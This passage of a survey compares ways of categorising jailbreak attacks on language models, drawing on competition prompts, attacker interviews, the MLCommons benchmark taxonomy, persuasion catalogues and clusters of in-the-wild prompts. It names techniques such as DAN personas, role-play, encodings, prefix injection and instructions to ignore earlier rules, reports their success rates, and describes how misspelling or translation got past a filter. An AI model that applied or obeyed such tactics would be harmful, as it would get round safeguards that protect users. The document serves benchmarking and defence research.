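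These links let the team list a combination as its own technique while still connecting it to its parts. But the total of 29 then includes both some combined attacks and the techniques they are made of. Simple and compound instructions occur in almost every prompt from the competition, so those two labels are of little use for distinguishing prompts.

GPT-4 labelled 1,000 of the prompts using the team's definitions, and its labels matched the team's about 75% of the time. The paper is inconsistent about which technique was most common after the two instruction types. It is context ignoring in the text but context continuation in the chart's caption, two names the team had introduced to avoid confusion.

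The competition's rules may also have shaped the list. One of the new techniques, context overflow, fills most of the model's available space, leaving room for only a short answer. That helped contestants because ChatGPT often added text after the required phrase, which made the attempt fail. Someone who wants a long, detailed answer to a harmful question would have little use for this technique. Inie and colleagues ask more generally whether the competition's fixed goal influenced the strategies people chose.

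### Techniques in attackers' own words

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, starting with those most active in online discussions of attacks on language models. They attached 265 tags to more than 2,000 passages in the interviews, then gradually grouped the tags. Most of the technique names came from the interviewees, but the team devised the broader strategies and categories.

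The team counted a way of attacking models as a technique even if only one person used it. This helps explain why the entries differ so much in scope. Base64 and ROT13 are separate techniques, although both are simple encodings, while "Scenarios" is a single technique that covers a gladiator fight, an emergency and a supposed training mode.

Interviews also bring in actions that a collection of prompts would miss. Regenerating a response, starting a new session and raising the temperature (a setting that makes the output more random) are all techniques in this catalogue, though none of them changes the wording of the prompt. The interviews gave the team an account of how people work, which they wanted more than a list of texts. They do not claim that the catalogue is exhaustive. It has 35 techniques but only 34 distinct names, because the use of stop sequences appears under two strategies.

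*Jailbreak Taxonomy*, from the AI security project 0din, adopts this scheme as a nested hierarchy. A category groups related strategies, a strategy is a general plan of attack, and a technique is the specific method that carries it out. In Inie's version, for example, inventing personas is a technique within the strategy of roleplaying, which belongs to the category of fictionalizing. Each technique has a known strategy and category, so anyone who labels attacks by technique can also count them at the other two levels.

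This only works if each technique has one parent. Stop sequences are an exception, so a label that gives only the technique would not determine the strategy. The three-level hierarchy also makes it possible to replace a catalogue's lowest entries without changing the upper ones. This is useful because Inie and colleagues observe that techniques often go out of date sooner than strategies, and their interviewees saw attacks stop working from one week to the next.

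### A merged catalogue put to the test

*Guarding the Guardrails* aligned the categories of earlier work, including all the catalogues above except Inie's, rather than setting out to find new techniques. It then adjusted the result to fit attacks collected for the study. The attacks came from 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome, who each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. There were nine tasks, such as eliciting bias, obtaining harmful information and revealing a hidden word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded, and the researchers labelled them by hand with as many techniques as applied.

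| Family | Subtypes | Examples of subtypes | Conversations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 3 | Role play, fictional framing | 696 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | 6 | Prefix injection, refusal suppression | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | 4 | Distracting instructions, very long prompts | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 6 | Appeals to authority, urgency | 250 | 14.4% |
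| Data poisoning | 3 | Gradual escalation, false premises | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 6 | Misspelling, split words | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | 3 | Claimed administrator mode | 100 | 11.0% |
| No technique | – | – | 110 | 6.4% |

"Data poisoning" here means filling the conversation with misleading material, rather than its usual meaning of corrupting a model's training data. The table leaves out 51 conversations that relied on strings found by automated methods, and 23.5% of those conversations succeeded.

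Impersonation and fiction was the most common family, appearing in 51.0% of the conversations. Pretence was also the most common among the prompts that Liu collected, but it appeared in nearly all of them. The success rates are harder to interpret because a family's rate depends partly on which other tactics and tasks the students combined it with. Most conversations had several labels, and each success counts towards every family involved, so the seven families together have 311 successes from only 185 successful conversations. The tasks also differed in difficulty, and one had a success rate of 48%.

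Success rates also vary widely within families. In the goal-conflict family, prefix injection succeeded in 31.1% of the conversations that used it (19 of about 61), compared with about 10% of the family's other conversations. A developer who looked only at the averages for the seven families would give goal conflict a low priority and overlook one of the most successful tactics in the study.

The team also tested whether the taxonomy could help a detector. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful attacks and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It recognized 65.9% of them without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. It caught thirteen attacks only with the taxonomy and two only without it. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the improvement is probably real for these conversations.

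It is less clear whether the detector got better at telling attacks from ordinary use, because all 91 conversations were attacks and a detector that flagged every conversation would have scored 100%. A long list of jailbreak techniques may have just made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation. The experiment also compared the full taxonomy only with no taxonomy, so it doesn't show whether the seven family names alone would have helped just as much.

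Naming the techniques was much harder than noticing an attack. In a second test, GPT-5 saw both sides of the conversation except the model's last reply, and had to identify the techniques that were about to succeed. Without the taxonomy, it found 22% of the correct family labels and 14% of the correct subtype labels. With the taxonomy, it found 26% and 20%. Part of this gain could come from knowing the team's vocabulary, because without the taxonomy GPT-5 gave free-form answers that the team had to translate into its own categories.

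### Persuasion as one entry or forty

Zeng and colleagues wanted fine categories because they were building a program to write attacks. They argued that designers of earlier jailbreaks had treated a model either as an algorithm to exploit or as a follower of instructions, and had neglected how people influence each other in ordinary conversation. Many existing templates were also written by hand, which made them easy to block and hard to reproduce systematically.

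The catalogue draws its techniques from psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. Each entry has a name, a definition and a harmless example in which one person urges another to stop smoking. The entries include logical appeal, expert endorsement, time pressure and false promises. The paper reports 13 broader strategies, although its table lists 15.

Zeng's team then trained a version of GPT-3.5 to take a plain request and the name of a technique and rewrite the request using that technique. Because the list has 40 labels instead of just "persuasion", a user can have the same request rewritten in 40 ways and see which ones work. The method succeeded on over 92% of requests within ten trials against Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now old models. This result shows that the list was useful for generating attacks, but not that models respond to 40 different things, since techniques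 that social scientists distinguish in people could have the same effect on a model.

The other catalogues give persuasion far less space.

| Catalogue | Place of persuasion | Entries within it |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | None of the ten patterns | 0 |
| Rao and colleagues | One of several things at the pragmatic level | 1 close match, repeating an instruction insistently |
| Inie and colleagues | One of 12 strategies | 3 |
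| *Guarding the Guardrails* | One of seven families | 6 |
| Zeng and colleagues | The whole catalogue | 40 |

Each row only partly subdivides the one above it. *Guarding the Guardrails* has six subtypes, and the one for urgency and scarcity can include both of Zeng's scarcity-based techniques, time pressure and supply scarcity. But another subtype, repeating an instruction, comes from Rao and colleagues and is not among Zeng's 40 techniques, so the six subtypes are not just a coarser version of Zeng's list.

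Catalogues also differ on what counts as persuasion. For example, an attacker may start with an innocent question and ask for slightly more at each turn. Zeng and colleagues class this as a persuasion technique called "foot-in-the-door", and Inie's team also puts it under persuasion, but calls it "escalating". In *Guarding the Guardrails*, it matches incremental poisoning, which belongs to the data poisoning family. Labellers using this last scheme would therefore count fewer persuasion attacks in the same set of conversations, even if all the labellers understood every conversation in the same way.

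Catalogues that agree on a prompt's broad label can still assign it to different techniques. One widely shared prompt asks the model to play a late grandmother who used to tell bedtime stories about her work at a weapons factory. Zeng and colleagues classify it as an emotional appeal, while Inie and colleagues classify it as distraction. Both are reasonable, because the prompt appeals to sympathy and gives the model something else to attend to. Zeng's team was looking for forms of social influence, and Inie's interviewees talked about slipping a request past a filter.

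### Why a risk register can use a single entry

ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American research organization MITRE, has listed jailbreaking as a single technique. A "technique" can therefore be as broad as everything in the catalogues above or, in Zeng's list, as narrow as giving a compliment.

This difference makes sense because organizations use a risk register to decide which threats apply to their systems, how serious they are and who should deal with them. The register has to list jailbreaking beside very different threats, such as data theft or tampering with training. Inie and colleagues describe a similar list of vulnerabilities, the Top 10 for language models from the software security group OWASP, which includes prompt injection, training data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information. Including 40 entries for persuasion in such a list would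 make the other threats harder to find.

More detail would also often leave the decision unchanged. Suppose a company is deciding whether to let a chatbot send payments. It needs to know that someone may be able to talk the chatbot out of its instructions, and what would happen then. If the remedy is to require a person to approve each payment, it matters little whether the attacker would use a persona or a false deadline. One of Inie's interviewees similarly concluded that, without a fix for prompt injection, developers should not build some applications.

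A single entry is also easier to maintain, because jailbreaks have remained possible even though individual prompts and techniques can stop working within weeks. However, the entry is of little use to people who must test the chatbot or train it to resist attacks, because it names the problem without listing which attacks to try.

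## Can every jailbreak be given exactly one label?

Most expert catalogues allow one prompt to have several labels. That suits a description of what attackers do, but it complicates a benchmark, which has to count attacks and compare success rates. MLCommons instead gives every attack in its jailbreak benchmark exactly one label. Maple and Tapwal's team set out this rule in February 2026 in version 0.7, which included a taxonomy built to support the rule but no model scores. Version 1.0 of the benchmark uses the same taxonomy.

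### Four families, eight categories and seventeen leaves

The taxonomy covers attacks that fit in a single text prompt and need no access to the model's internals. It excludes multi-turn conversations and instructions hidden in documents. It has four families, each with two categories, and the categories contain 17 leaves in all.

| Family | What the attacker changes | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | The wording or spelling of the request, but not its meaning | Plain perturbations; perturbations made for reuse |
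| Encoding abuse | How the text is represented or formatted | Encoding and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas |
| Overt carriers | The open instructions that accompany the request | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
| Composition and ordering | The arrangement of parts within the prompt | Content framing and deception; fragment assembly |

A wrapper places the request inside a structured format, such as a block of data. The categories divide into narrower leaves. For instance, plain perturbations are split into small changes to characters and rewordings of a phrase or sentence.

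The composition and ordering family covers prompts that work because of how their parts are arranged, such as a request broken into fragments for the model to reassemble. Despite the family's name, combining tactics is not enough to place a prompt in it.

### The six requirements

Maple and Tapwal's team started from three things a benchmark needs from its categories. Different people should give the same prompt the same label, the categories should support a balanced sample of attacks, and each category should keep its meaning as new attacks appear. The team derived six requirements from these needs and from faults they saw in earlier taxonomies.

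| Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Include only single prompts sent to a finished model | If a test also covers tampered training data or faulty tools, nobody can tell whether the prompt caused a failure |
| Divide the top level by how prompts get past safeguards | Grouping by outcome puts encodings and rewordings together and hides which defence failed |
| Give each prompt exactly one leaf | A prompt in several categories inflates coverage and makes releases hard to compare |
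| Use one splitting rule at each node | If a branch divides by intent, format and strategy at once, a new attack may fit several places |
| Base every category on prompts that testers can run | Testers cannot turn a vague category such as "indirect reasoning abuse" into a test |
| Cover the main families of attack | A benchmark made up mostly of role-play would miss attacks that cause many real failures |

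A node is any point in the hierarchy, and its splitting rule is the single criterion that separates the branches below it.

The team checked eight earlier frameworks against these six requirements. None met more than three, while the team's own taxonomy met all six. This is not strong evidence that the new taxonomy is better in general, because the team wrote the requirements for its own benchmark. The team acknowledges that other schemes serve other purposes, such as keeping a risk register or assigning problems to engineering teams.

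The requirements also reflect the needs of the auditors and regulators who will read the results. MLCommons (2026) argued when announcing the taxonomy that informal collections of attacks make it hard to justify coverage claims to them. Explicit categories and placement rules at least let an auditor check which kinds of attack a benchmark includes and ask why it omits others.

### How the procedure arrived at seventeen

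The MLCommons team adapted its procedure mainly from a method that Nickerson and colleagues published in 2013 for building taxonomies in information systems research. The designer first chooses a "meta-characteristic", a single criterion that governs every later division. The team chose the way an attacker manipulates one prompt to make a model violate its safety constraints. This rules out dividing any branch by hazard, the attacker's intent or the part of the system under attack.

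The designer also decides whether to build one hierarchy or several independent dimensions. Maple and Tapwal's team chose one hierarchy because it makes it simpler to assign each attack to a single leaf. They then built the taxonomy in five main steps:

1. Collect attacks from four academic databases and from online lists, following a search protocol fixed in advance. Each item is a reusable kind of attack, not one handwritten prompt.
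2. Draft a hierarchy from existing knowledge, with a splitting rule for every node.
3. Place each collected attack in the leaf for its dominant mechanism. Flag any attack that fits several leaves, fits none or makes a leaf too vague.
4. Tighten the definitions. If that fails, split nodes that mix different kinds of manipulation and merge nodes that people cannot reliably tell apart.
5. Place the whole collection again, and repeat until the hierarchy meets the stopping rules.

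The fourth step, splitting and merging leaves, has the most effect on how fine the taxonomy is. If a draft had one leaf for all disguised text, the team would split it, because it would contain both misspellings, which change the surface of the text, and Base64, which changes how the text is represented. If the draft also had separate leaves for screenplays and short stories, and labellers kept confusing them, the team would merge them, even though a writer could explain the difference. The final number of leaves therefore depends on what labellers can distinguish as well as on how attacks vary.

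The team set five objective stopping rules:

- The attacks require no new type of node.
- No node needs splitting or merging.
- No two nodes cover the same mechanism.
- Every leaf and every major node above it has at least one real example.
- Every collected attack fits exactly one leaf.

The subjective rules require a hierarchy of manageable size, distinctions that practitioners understand and enough coverage for current attacks.

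These labels make the procedure sound more mechanical than it is, since deciding whether a node needs splitting also takes judgement. The subjective rules directly limit how fine the categories can be. The team wanted to avoid flat hierarchies with dozens of leaves, so a scheme with hundreds, such as Iyer and colleagues' 507, would probably fail those rules however well it described the attacks. The team stopped at seventeen based on the attacks it had collected and its view of what is usable, and another team following the same steps could stop at a different number.

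When an attack fits no existing category, the team describes what is new about it, proposes a branch, looks for other attacks that use the same trick, and reclassifies the collection with the branch in place. The team keeps the branch only if the branch explains something that the old categories did not. One candidate could be an attack that exploits the limit on how much text a model can process, such as the context overflow technique that Schulhoff and colleagues found in their competition.

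The taxonomy is supposed to grow by adding leaves, while existing families and categories keep their meaning. Adding a leaf for a new kind of attack doesn't change old labels, but if an existing leaf is split, someone has to re-examine its old prompts. Results for the category above it would still be comparable with earlier ones, since the split only refines that category.

### Which tactic is dominant?

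The one-label rule works for a prompt that combines tactics only if one tactic dominates. Maple and Tapwal's team leave prompts with no dominant tactic for a future version.

The running example is hard to give one label because its four tactics plausibly belong to four different families. The story is a form of content framing, which falls under composition and ordering. The persona is role-play, which falls under overt carriers. The disguised word is a perturbation if the user misspells it. The dictated opening most closely matches encoding abuse, which includes rigid formatting.

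A labeller would probably choose role-play, because the character is obvious and the story supports it. The benchmark would then credit any success to role-play, with no record of the disguised word or the dictated opening. Another labeller might decide that no single tactic dominates and exclude the prompt.

"Dominant" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the most conspicuous tactic in the text or the one that does most to make the attack succeed. The team wants category membership to depend only on observable properties of the prompt, but it also describes placing prompts by the primary mechanism that gets unsafe intent past the guardrails, which is a claim about cause and effect.

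The two meanings can give different labels. Suppose the running example succeeds in 60% of attempts on each of two models. On model A, removing the persona cuts the rate to 10%, while correcting the disguised word cuts it only to 55%. On model B, the effects are reversed. The same text succeeds mainly because of the persona on A and the disguised word on B, so one fixed label cannot describe both results.

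The two categories in the perturbation family differ partly in how attackers produce the text. In one, a person edits a single prompt by hand; in the other, an automated process finds changes that work on many prompts. Both include rewordings, so a person and a program could write the same reworded request, and a labeller who saw only the text couldn't tell which category it belonged to. This matters less within the benchmark, where the testers know how they made each prompt, than it would for prompts found online.

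The taxonomy met its stopping rule that every collected attack should fit one leaf, but the team had made this easier by setting mixed prompts aside and excluding studies that gave too little detail for unambiguous placement. Published papers may also describe an attack in terms of one main idea, whereas *WildTeaming at Scale* found about six tactics per prompt in jailbreaks that ordinary users wrote. This suggests that a single label would leave out most of the tactics in a typical user-written prompt. It doesn't show how many real prompts would be set aside as mixed, because a prompt with six tactics can still have a dominant one.

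### What single labels make comparable

The main argument for using one label is that a benchmark needs stable success rates more than a full description of every prompt. In version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons described attacks under headings such as template-based, encoding-based and optimization-based. A template optimized by a program could fit two of these headings. If one release counted it as template-based and the next as optimization-based, the success rates for both headings could change even if the models stayed the same.

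Single labels also make the arithmetic simple. If category i contains a share wᵢ of the attack prompts and has a success rate rᵢ, the overall success rate is

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ.

Suppose role-play prompts succeed 40% of the time and all others succeed 10% of the time. If role-play makes up half of the prompts, the overall rate is 25%. If the next release of the prompt set cuts role-play to a quarter, the overall rate falls to 17.5%, although the models are no safer. The category rates show that only the mix of attacks has changed. This weighted average does not work when a prompt has several labels, because the shares then add up to more than one.

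Another reason to give each jailbreak one label is that it limits the number of results to report. With one label per jailbreak, a benchmark with 17 leaves can report 17 success rates. If any combination of leaves can occur, there are 2¹⁷ − 1 = 131,071 possible sets of labels. Even the eight categories allow 255 combinations, too many for most benchmarks to test properly.

However, the mix of prompts within a category can also change. Suppose plain role-play succeeds 30% of the time and role-play with a disguised word succeeds 50% of the time. If the share of role-play prompts with a disguised word rises from half to nine tenths, the category's success rate rises from 40% to 48%. With single labels, models would seem to have become more vulnerable to role-play, though neither success rate changed. MLCommons can limit this problem because it generates the prompts itself and records the settings,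 but a researcher who labels prompts from chat logs cannot.

Generating the prompts also makes labelling easier. For version 1.0, Maple and Yucel's team assigned each of the twelve implemented attacks to one leaf. All the prompts an attack produces can share its label, so the team didn't have to label each prompt separately.

A comparison needs more than stable labels. Attacks had a smaller effect in version 1.0 than in version 0.5, but Maple and Yucel's team warn against treating this as evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and automated judges all changed.

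### The case for several labels

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK: PIAtlas*, do without a one-label rule in their taxonomy of prompt injection. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security, and this is a different survey from the *SoK* with seven types.) They define six classes by the part of the text that an attacker uses to influence the model:

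- the instruction itself
- its apparent source
- how easily an inspector can read it
- the reason it gives for complying
- the situation or role it describes
- the form it requires for the response

The classes are separate, but an attack can have labels from several of them. Damianakis and Psounis treat these combinations as a property of the attacks, not a fault in the classes.

They merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions and had a language model label several thousand of them, with human checks on the process. Every label comes with the words in the prompt that support it. This also lets an auditor dispute one label without having to decide which tactic was most important.

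They found that attacks usually combine several techniques from only a few of the classes, so a one-label rule loses more information in a fine scheme than in a coarse one. For example, an attack that uses five techniques from two classes would lose four of its five technique labels but only one of its two class labels.

*PIAtlas* covers attacks that override the instructions of an application or user, so the running example would qualify only if it did that. The paper's classes can still describe the example. The story and persona belong to the situation, the disguised word affects how easily an inspector can read the request, and the dictated opening controls the form of the response.

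| Tactic in the running example | One label, MLCommons | Several labels, MLCommons families | Several labels, *PIAtlas* classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | Not recorded | Composition and ordering | Situation |
| Persona | Role-play and templates | Overt carriers | Situation |
| Disguised word | Not recorded | Perturbation | Ease of inspection |
| Dictated opening | Not recorded | Encoding abuse | Form of response |

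The one-label column shows the label chosen by a labeller who considers role-play dominant. The next column uses the MLCommons families but drops MLCommons's rule that each jailbreak gets only one label.

The methodology of the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) goes further and treats a jailbreak as usually a combination of several distinct techniques, which it calls primitives. Each primitive acts on one or more "input layers", the named regions of the input that an attack can manipulate. Listing each primitive with its layers would preserve a detail that ordinary labels lose. For example, the labels "persona" and "encoding" don't distinguish a prompt that encodes only the request from one that also encodes the persona's instructions, but the list would show which parts were encoded.

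A taxonomy with a separate class for combined attacks, such as the one Peláez-González and colleagues use, may still need a rule about which label takes priority. *JailBound* has a hybrid class, but it also has classes for fictional scenarios and forced openings, and the running example could fit all three.

Another compromise is to give each attack one label on each of several dimensions. Rao and colleagues do this in part by classifying technique separately from intent. A scheme could also have separate dimensions for how a prompt changes its wording, what role it assigns and what form of answer it requires, with "none" as an option for each. The running example would get one label per dimension, so labelers wouldn't have to choose its main tactic. But if a prompt used two different disguises, they would still have to choose between them, because both belong to the same dimension.

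Giving a jailbreak several labels does not show which tactic made it succeed. The running example has four tactics, so a tester could keep the request fixed and try all 2⁴ = 16 combinations of tactics present or absent. Comparing their success rates on one model would show the effect of each tactic and whether some work only together. Ten tactics would need 1,024 versions, so testers would have to study a selection.

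### Do people agree on the labels?

The one-leaf rule could reduce agreement between labellers, although Maple and Tapwal's team expect it to produce high agreement. Two people may both notice all four tactics in the running example, but one may consider the persona dominant and the other the story. Under the MLCommons taxonomy, they would then disagree even about the family. If they could assign several labels, they would agree completely.

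A single label can also hide disagreement. One person may notice only the persona and the disguised word, while another notices the persona and the dictated opening. Both might choose role-play as the single label, and this would count as full agreement. If they could give several labels, they would share only one of the three they used between them.

The version 1.0 report gives agreement figures for judgements of the models' responses, not of the attacks, so they don't show how consistently people would assign a prompt to one of the 17 leaves. Nine people independently reviewed 40 responses, and their reliability on whether a response was unsafe was 0.88. Reliability was lower for the two more detailed judgements behind that verdict, at 0.54 for whether the response made the harmful behaviour seem acceptable and 0.63 for whether it gave practical help.

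Other schemes provide only indirect evidence. The agreement figures from the Schulhoff and Iyer studies involve labels that language models assigned. Damianakis and Psounis compared their labels with clusters that an algorithm found using sentence embeddings. When they instructed the embedding model to represent how a prompt was built rather than the request it contained, agreement was about halfway between chance and a perfect match. This suggests that much of the structure is visible in the text, but it doesn't measure whether two people would assign the same labels.

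Tactics are so unevenly distributed that a useful study of attack labels would have to report kappa as well as raw agreement. For two labellers, the formula for Cohen's kappa is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people each label 90% of prompts as role-play and 10% as something else, and they agree on 90% of the prompts. By chance alone they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so kappa is only 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

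The study would also have to include prompts with no obvious dominant tactic and count "exclude this prompt" as a possible decision. If it measured agreement only on the prompts left after exclusions, agreement could be high even if labellers had disagreed about which to exclude.

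## What categories emerge from users' own prompts?

Expert catalogues and the MLCommons taxonomy give labellers a predefined list of categories. Researchers can instead collect in-the-wild prompts, which ordinary users wrote or shared online, and have an algorithm group them. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the wording of whole prompts and found 131 groups. *WildTeaming at Scale* used GPT-4 to identify the tactics in each prompt, then clustered GPT-4's descriptions of those tactics into 5,688 groups.

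### Grouping prompts by their wording

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets, all posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way or posted them somewhere devoted to jailbreaks. To check the labels, three people separately judged 200 of the jailbreaks and 200 of the other prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.925).

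These figures come from the final version, which Shen and colleagues published at a computer security conference in 2024. The first version, from August 2023, had 666 jailbreaks among 6,387 prompts, with data ending in May 2023. The extra months of data changed one of the main findings. The first version describes a move from public platforms to private ones such as Discord, but in the final version websites supplied more than 75% of the jailbreaks from September 2023 onwards. The final version also tests six models instead of five.

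To compare two prompts, the team used the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A common way to turn this distance d into a similarity, for texts of lengths a and b, is

similarity = 1 − d / max(a, b).

Three edits turn "story" into "stories", so their similarity is 1 − 3/7 = 0.57. Because the measure ignores meaning, "story" scores 0.8 with "stork" but only 0.2 with "tale". Between prompts of several hundred words, though, a high score usually means that somebody edited a copy of one to make the other, or that both come from the same original.

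The team then built a graph of the prompts, linking any two with a similarity above 0.5. The 1,405 prompts have 986,310 possible links, and the threshold kept 0.457% of them, or about 4,500.

Links alone do not settle the groups, because of the problem with chains of matches described in the first section. The team therefore looked for communities, which are sets of prompts with many links among themselves and few to the rest. The standard score for such a division is its modularity,

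Q = Σ [Lᵢ / m − (kᵢ / 2m)²],

where m is the number of links in the graph, Lᵢ is the number inside community i, and kᵢ is the total number of link ends attached to its prompts. The second term is the share of links that would fall inside the community by chance.

Suppose six prompts form two triangles, with a single link between the triangles, so m = 7. If each triangle is a community, Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 0.36. If all six prompts are one community, Q = 1 − 1 = 0. Splitting the prompts into two communities therefore gives higher modularity, even though a chain of matches connects all six. In Shen's graph, each link also has a weight equal to the similarity between its two prompts, so sums of weights replace the counts.

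The Louvain algorithm searches for a division with high modularity. It starts with every prompt on its own, moves prompts into neighbouring communities as long as this raises modularity, then treats each community as a single point and repeats. It found 131 communities, with a modularity of 0.851. Three other algorithms found 127, 130 and 140, so the choice of algorithm made little difference to the number of communities. The similarity threshold could matter more, but the team gives no count for any value other than 0.5, which it chose after looking at how the similarities were distributed.

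### What the largest communities contain

About nine in ten communities had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small communities appeared in two sources, came from two user accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger ones averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues read the prompts in the eleven largest communities and named each community. Seven of these eleven show how much the communities differ.

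| Community | What its prompts do | Average length in tokens | Days from first to last appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Turn ChatGPT into a character called DAN who has no rules | 426 | 276 |
| Advanced | Combine a claimed special mode with several other tactics | 934 | 280 |
| Opposite | Ask for a normal answer and one from a character who contradicts it | 454 | 224 |
| Virtualization | Set up a fictional world and place other tactics inside it | 850 | 68 |
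| Anarchy | Ask for unethical or amoral responses | 328 | 159 |
| Narrative | Require answers in a narrative style | 1,050 | 204 |
| Exception | Claim that the usual ethical rules do not apply to this conversation | 588 | 123 |

The lifespans of Narrative and Exception are probably too short, because both were still appearing in December 2023, when the data end.

The communities do not divide prompts by tactic, although their names suggest they do. DAN is among the ten most characteristic keywords of at least four of the eleven, so one persona is spread over several communities. Conversely, the Advanced prompts combine an order to ignore earlier instructions, a claimed developer mode, a false story about why the model has not heard of that mode, and a demand that it invent any answer it does not know. An expert catalogue would probably list these as three or four techniques, but they form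 one community because people copied them together.

Copied wording can also include a topic. ChatGPT wrote a set of political campaign emails when Shen's team asked for them, but refused when the team put the same request inside a prompt from the Exception community. It refused because the prompt had assigned it a sexual role and the emails did not suit the character. Someone who classified this prompt only by its claim to be exempt from the rules would not have predicted the refusal.

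Some communities are also much looser than others. Shen and colleagues measured how directly the prompts in each community connect to one another, with higher scores meaning closer connections. Virtualization scored 0.975 and Exception 0.463, which suggests that many Exception prompts are linked only through intermediate versions.

The team also compared prompts by meaning, using sentence embeddings. Most jailbreaks were close to ordinary prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game. Grouping whole prompts this way would therefore have mixed many jailbreaks with harmless role-play.

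### Do the communities predict success?

For the main test, Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the eleven communities: the earliest, the latest, the most central and two at random. They combined each prompt with 390 questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricts, and asked every question five times. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the jailbreaks succeeded 68.5% of the time, compared with 41.0% for the questions alone.

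The plain rate is high because the model answered some of the questions without a jailbreak. It helped with 96.7% of questions about political lobbying, and the jailbreaks lowered this to 89.6%. For illegal activity, the jailbreaks raised the rate from 5.3% to 51.7%.

The best prompt in the Advanced community succeeded at least 99% of the time on GPT-3.5, and the best in a community called Toxic, which demands profanity in every sentence, did about as well. But popularity did not predict success well. A random sample of 129 prompts from the small communities averaged 64.4%, and 16 of them succeeded more than 95% of the time. The difference between 64.4% and 68.5% may not be meaningful, since the automated judge matched human labels on only about 90% of a 400-response sample.

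The team then repeated the test on two later versions of GPT-3.5.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain questions | Eleven largest communities | Small communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

The November version was no stricter about plain questions, but it refused even a harmless arithmetic question when the team put it inside jailbreak prompts that had stopped working. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognized such prompts.

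If so, the safeguard depended heavily on exact wording. Misspelling 5% of the words raised the average success rate from 10.3% to 38.8%, and translating the prompts into Chinese and back raised it to 34.4%. Attackers would typically have needed several attempts to do better than the original prompt. A prompt with 5% of its words misspelled is far more than 50% similar to the original, so Shen's method would put both in the same community. Communities are therefore useful for tracing how a text spreads, but two prompts in the same community can have very different chances of getting past a filter.

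### Extracting tactics from inside prompts

The WildTeaming researchers started from two public collections of conversations with chatbots, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Nobody had asked these users to attack a model. The mining stage had five steps:

1. Take the conversations with a single exchange in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged either the prompt or the response.
2. Send each prompt to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and keep the prompt if Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged the new response harmful. This left 16,854 prompts.
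3. Read about 200 of these prompts by hand and define 35 seed tactics.
4. Have GPT-4 reduce each prompt to the plain request behind it, then list every tactic that separates the two.
5. Cluster the definitions of the tactics to remove duplicates.

The second step was meant to remove prompts that made no real attempt to get past a safeguard. But a lightly trained model may answer some harmful requests that contain no tactic, and the filter would keep those. It would also discard prompts that worked only on a more capable model. A model with 7 billion parameters can probably read Base64 no better than GPT-3.5 Turbo could, so the collection may contain too few prompts that use encodings.

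The seed tactics vary in breadth. One covers any detailed context or complicated narrative, while four others each cover disguising the request in a single format (a conversation, a play script, a JSON file or a CSV file). Some are hard to tell apart. For example, one adds positive reasons to offset the harm in a request, and another gives the harmful action a good moral cause.

For each prompt, GPT-4 received the list of seed tactics with their definitions. For every tactic it found, it had to quote the relevant words and explain how the tactic worked. It could name and define a new tactic only if nothing similar was on the list. This produced 105,438 mentions of tactics, an average of 6.26 per prompt.

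The researchers compared definitions instead of names because GPT-4 sometimes gave very different names to tactics with the same definition. They computed a sentence embedding of each definition with the Nomic Embed model and clustered the embeddings at a similarity threshold of 0.75. This produced 5,688 clusters, with an average of about 18.5 mentions each.

### Why the two counts differ so much

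WildTeaming used twelve times as many prompts as Shen and colleagues and found 43 times as many groups. The larger sample explains only part of the difference. The WildTeaming team found 510 tactic clusters in the 666 jailbreaks from Shen's first version, almost four times the number of communities that Shen's team later found in more than twice as many prompts.

The main reason is that the two methods count different things. Suppose 100 people each copy the running example, which uses four tactics, and make small edits. Shen's method would find one community. WildTeaming's method, if it worked perfectly, would find 400 mentions of tactics in four clusters.

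Now suppose that 100 people who have never seen the prompt each write their own, using the same four tactics. Their wording would differ, so few of the prompts would be linked and Shen's method would find no large community. WildTeaming's method would again find 400 mentions in four clusters. Shen's communities group texts copied from one another, while WildTeaming's clusters are meant to group uses of the same tactic, even in unrelated texts.

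The prompts also came from different sources. People who post a jailbreak online usually want others to reuse it, so many of Shen's prompts are templates that work with any question. A prompt in a chat log was written for one request and often includes details from it, so GPT-4 has more to describe, including things that have little to do with getting past a refusal.

### Tactics, topics, genres and rewordings

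*WildTeaming at Scale* prints definitions from five of its clusters, 27 in all. They show both good and questionable merges.

| Cluster | Definitions printed | Do they describe one tactic? |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a fictional scenario | 7 | Yes, all seven put the request in an imaginary setting |
| Playing a rule-breaking entity | 5 | Mostly, but one threatens the model's existence |
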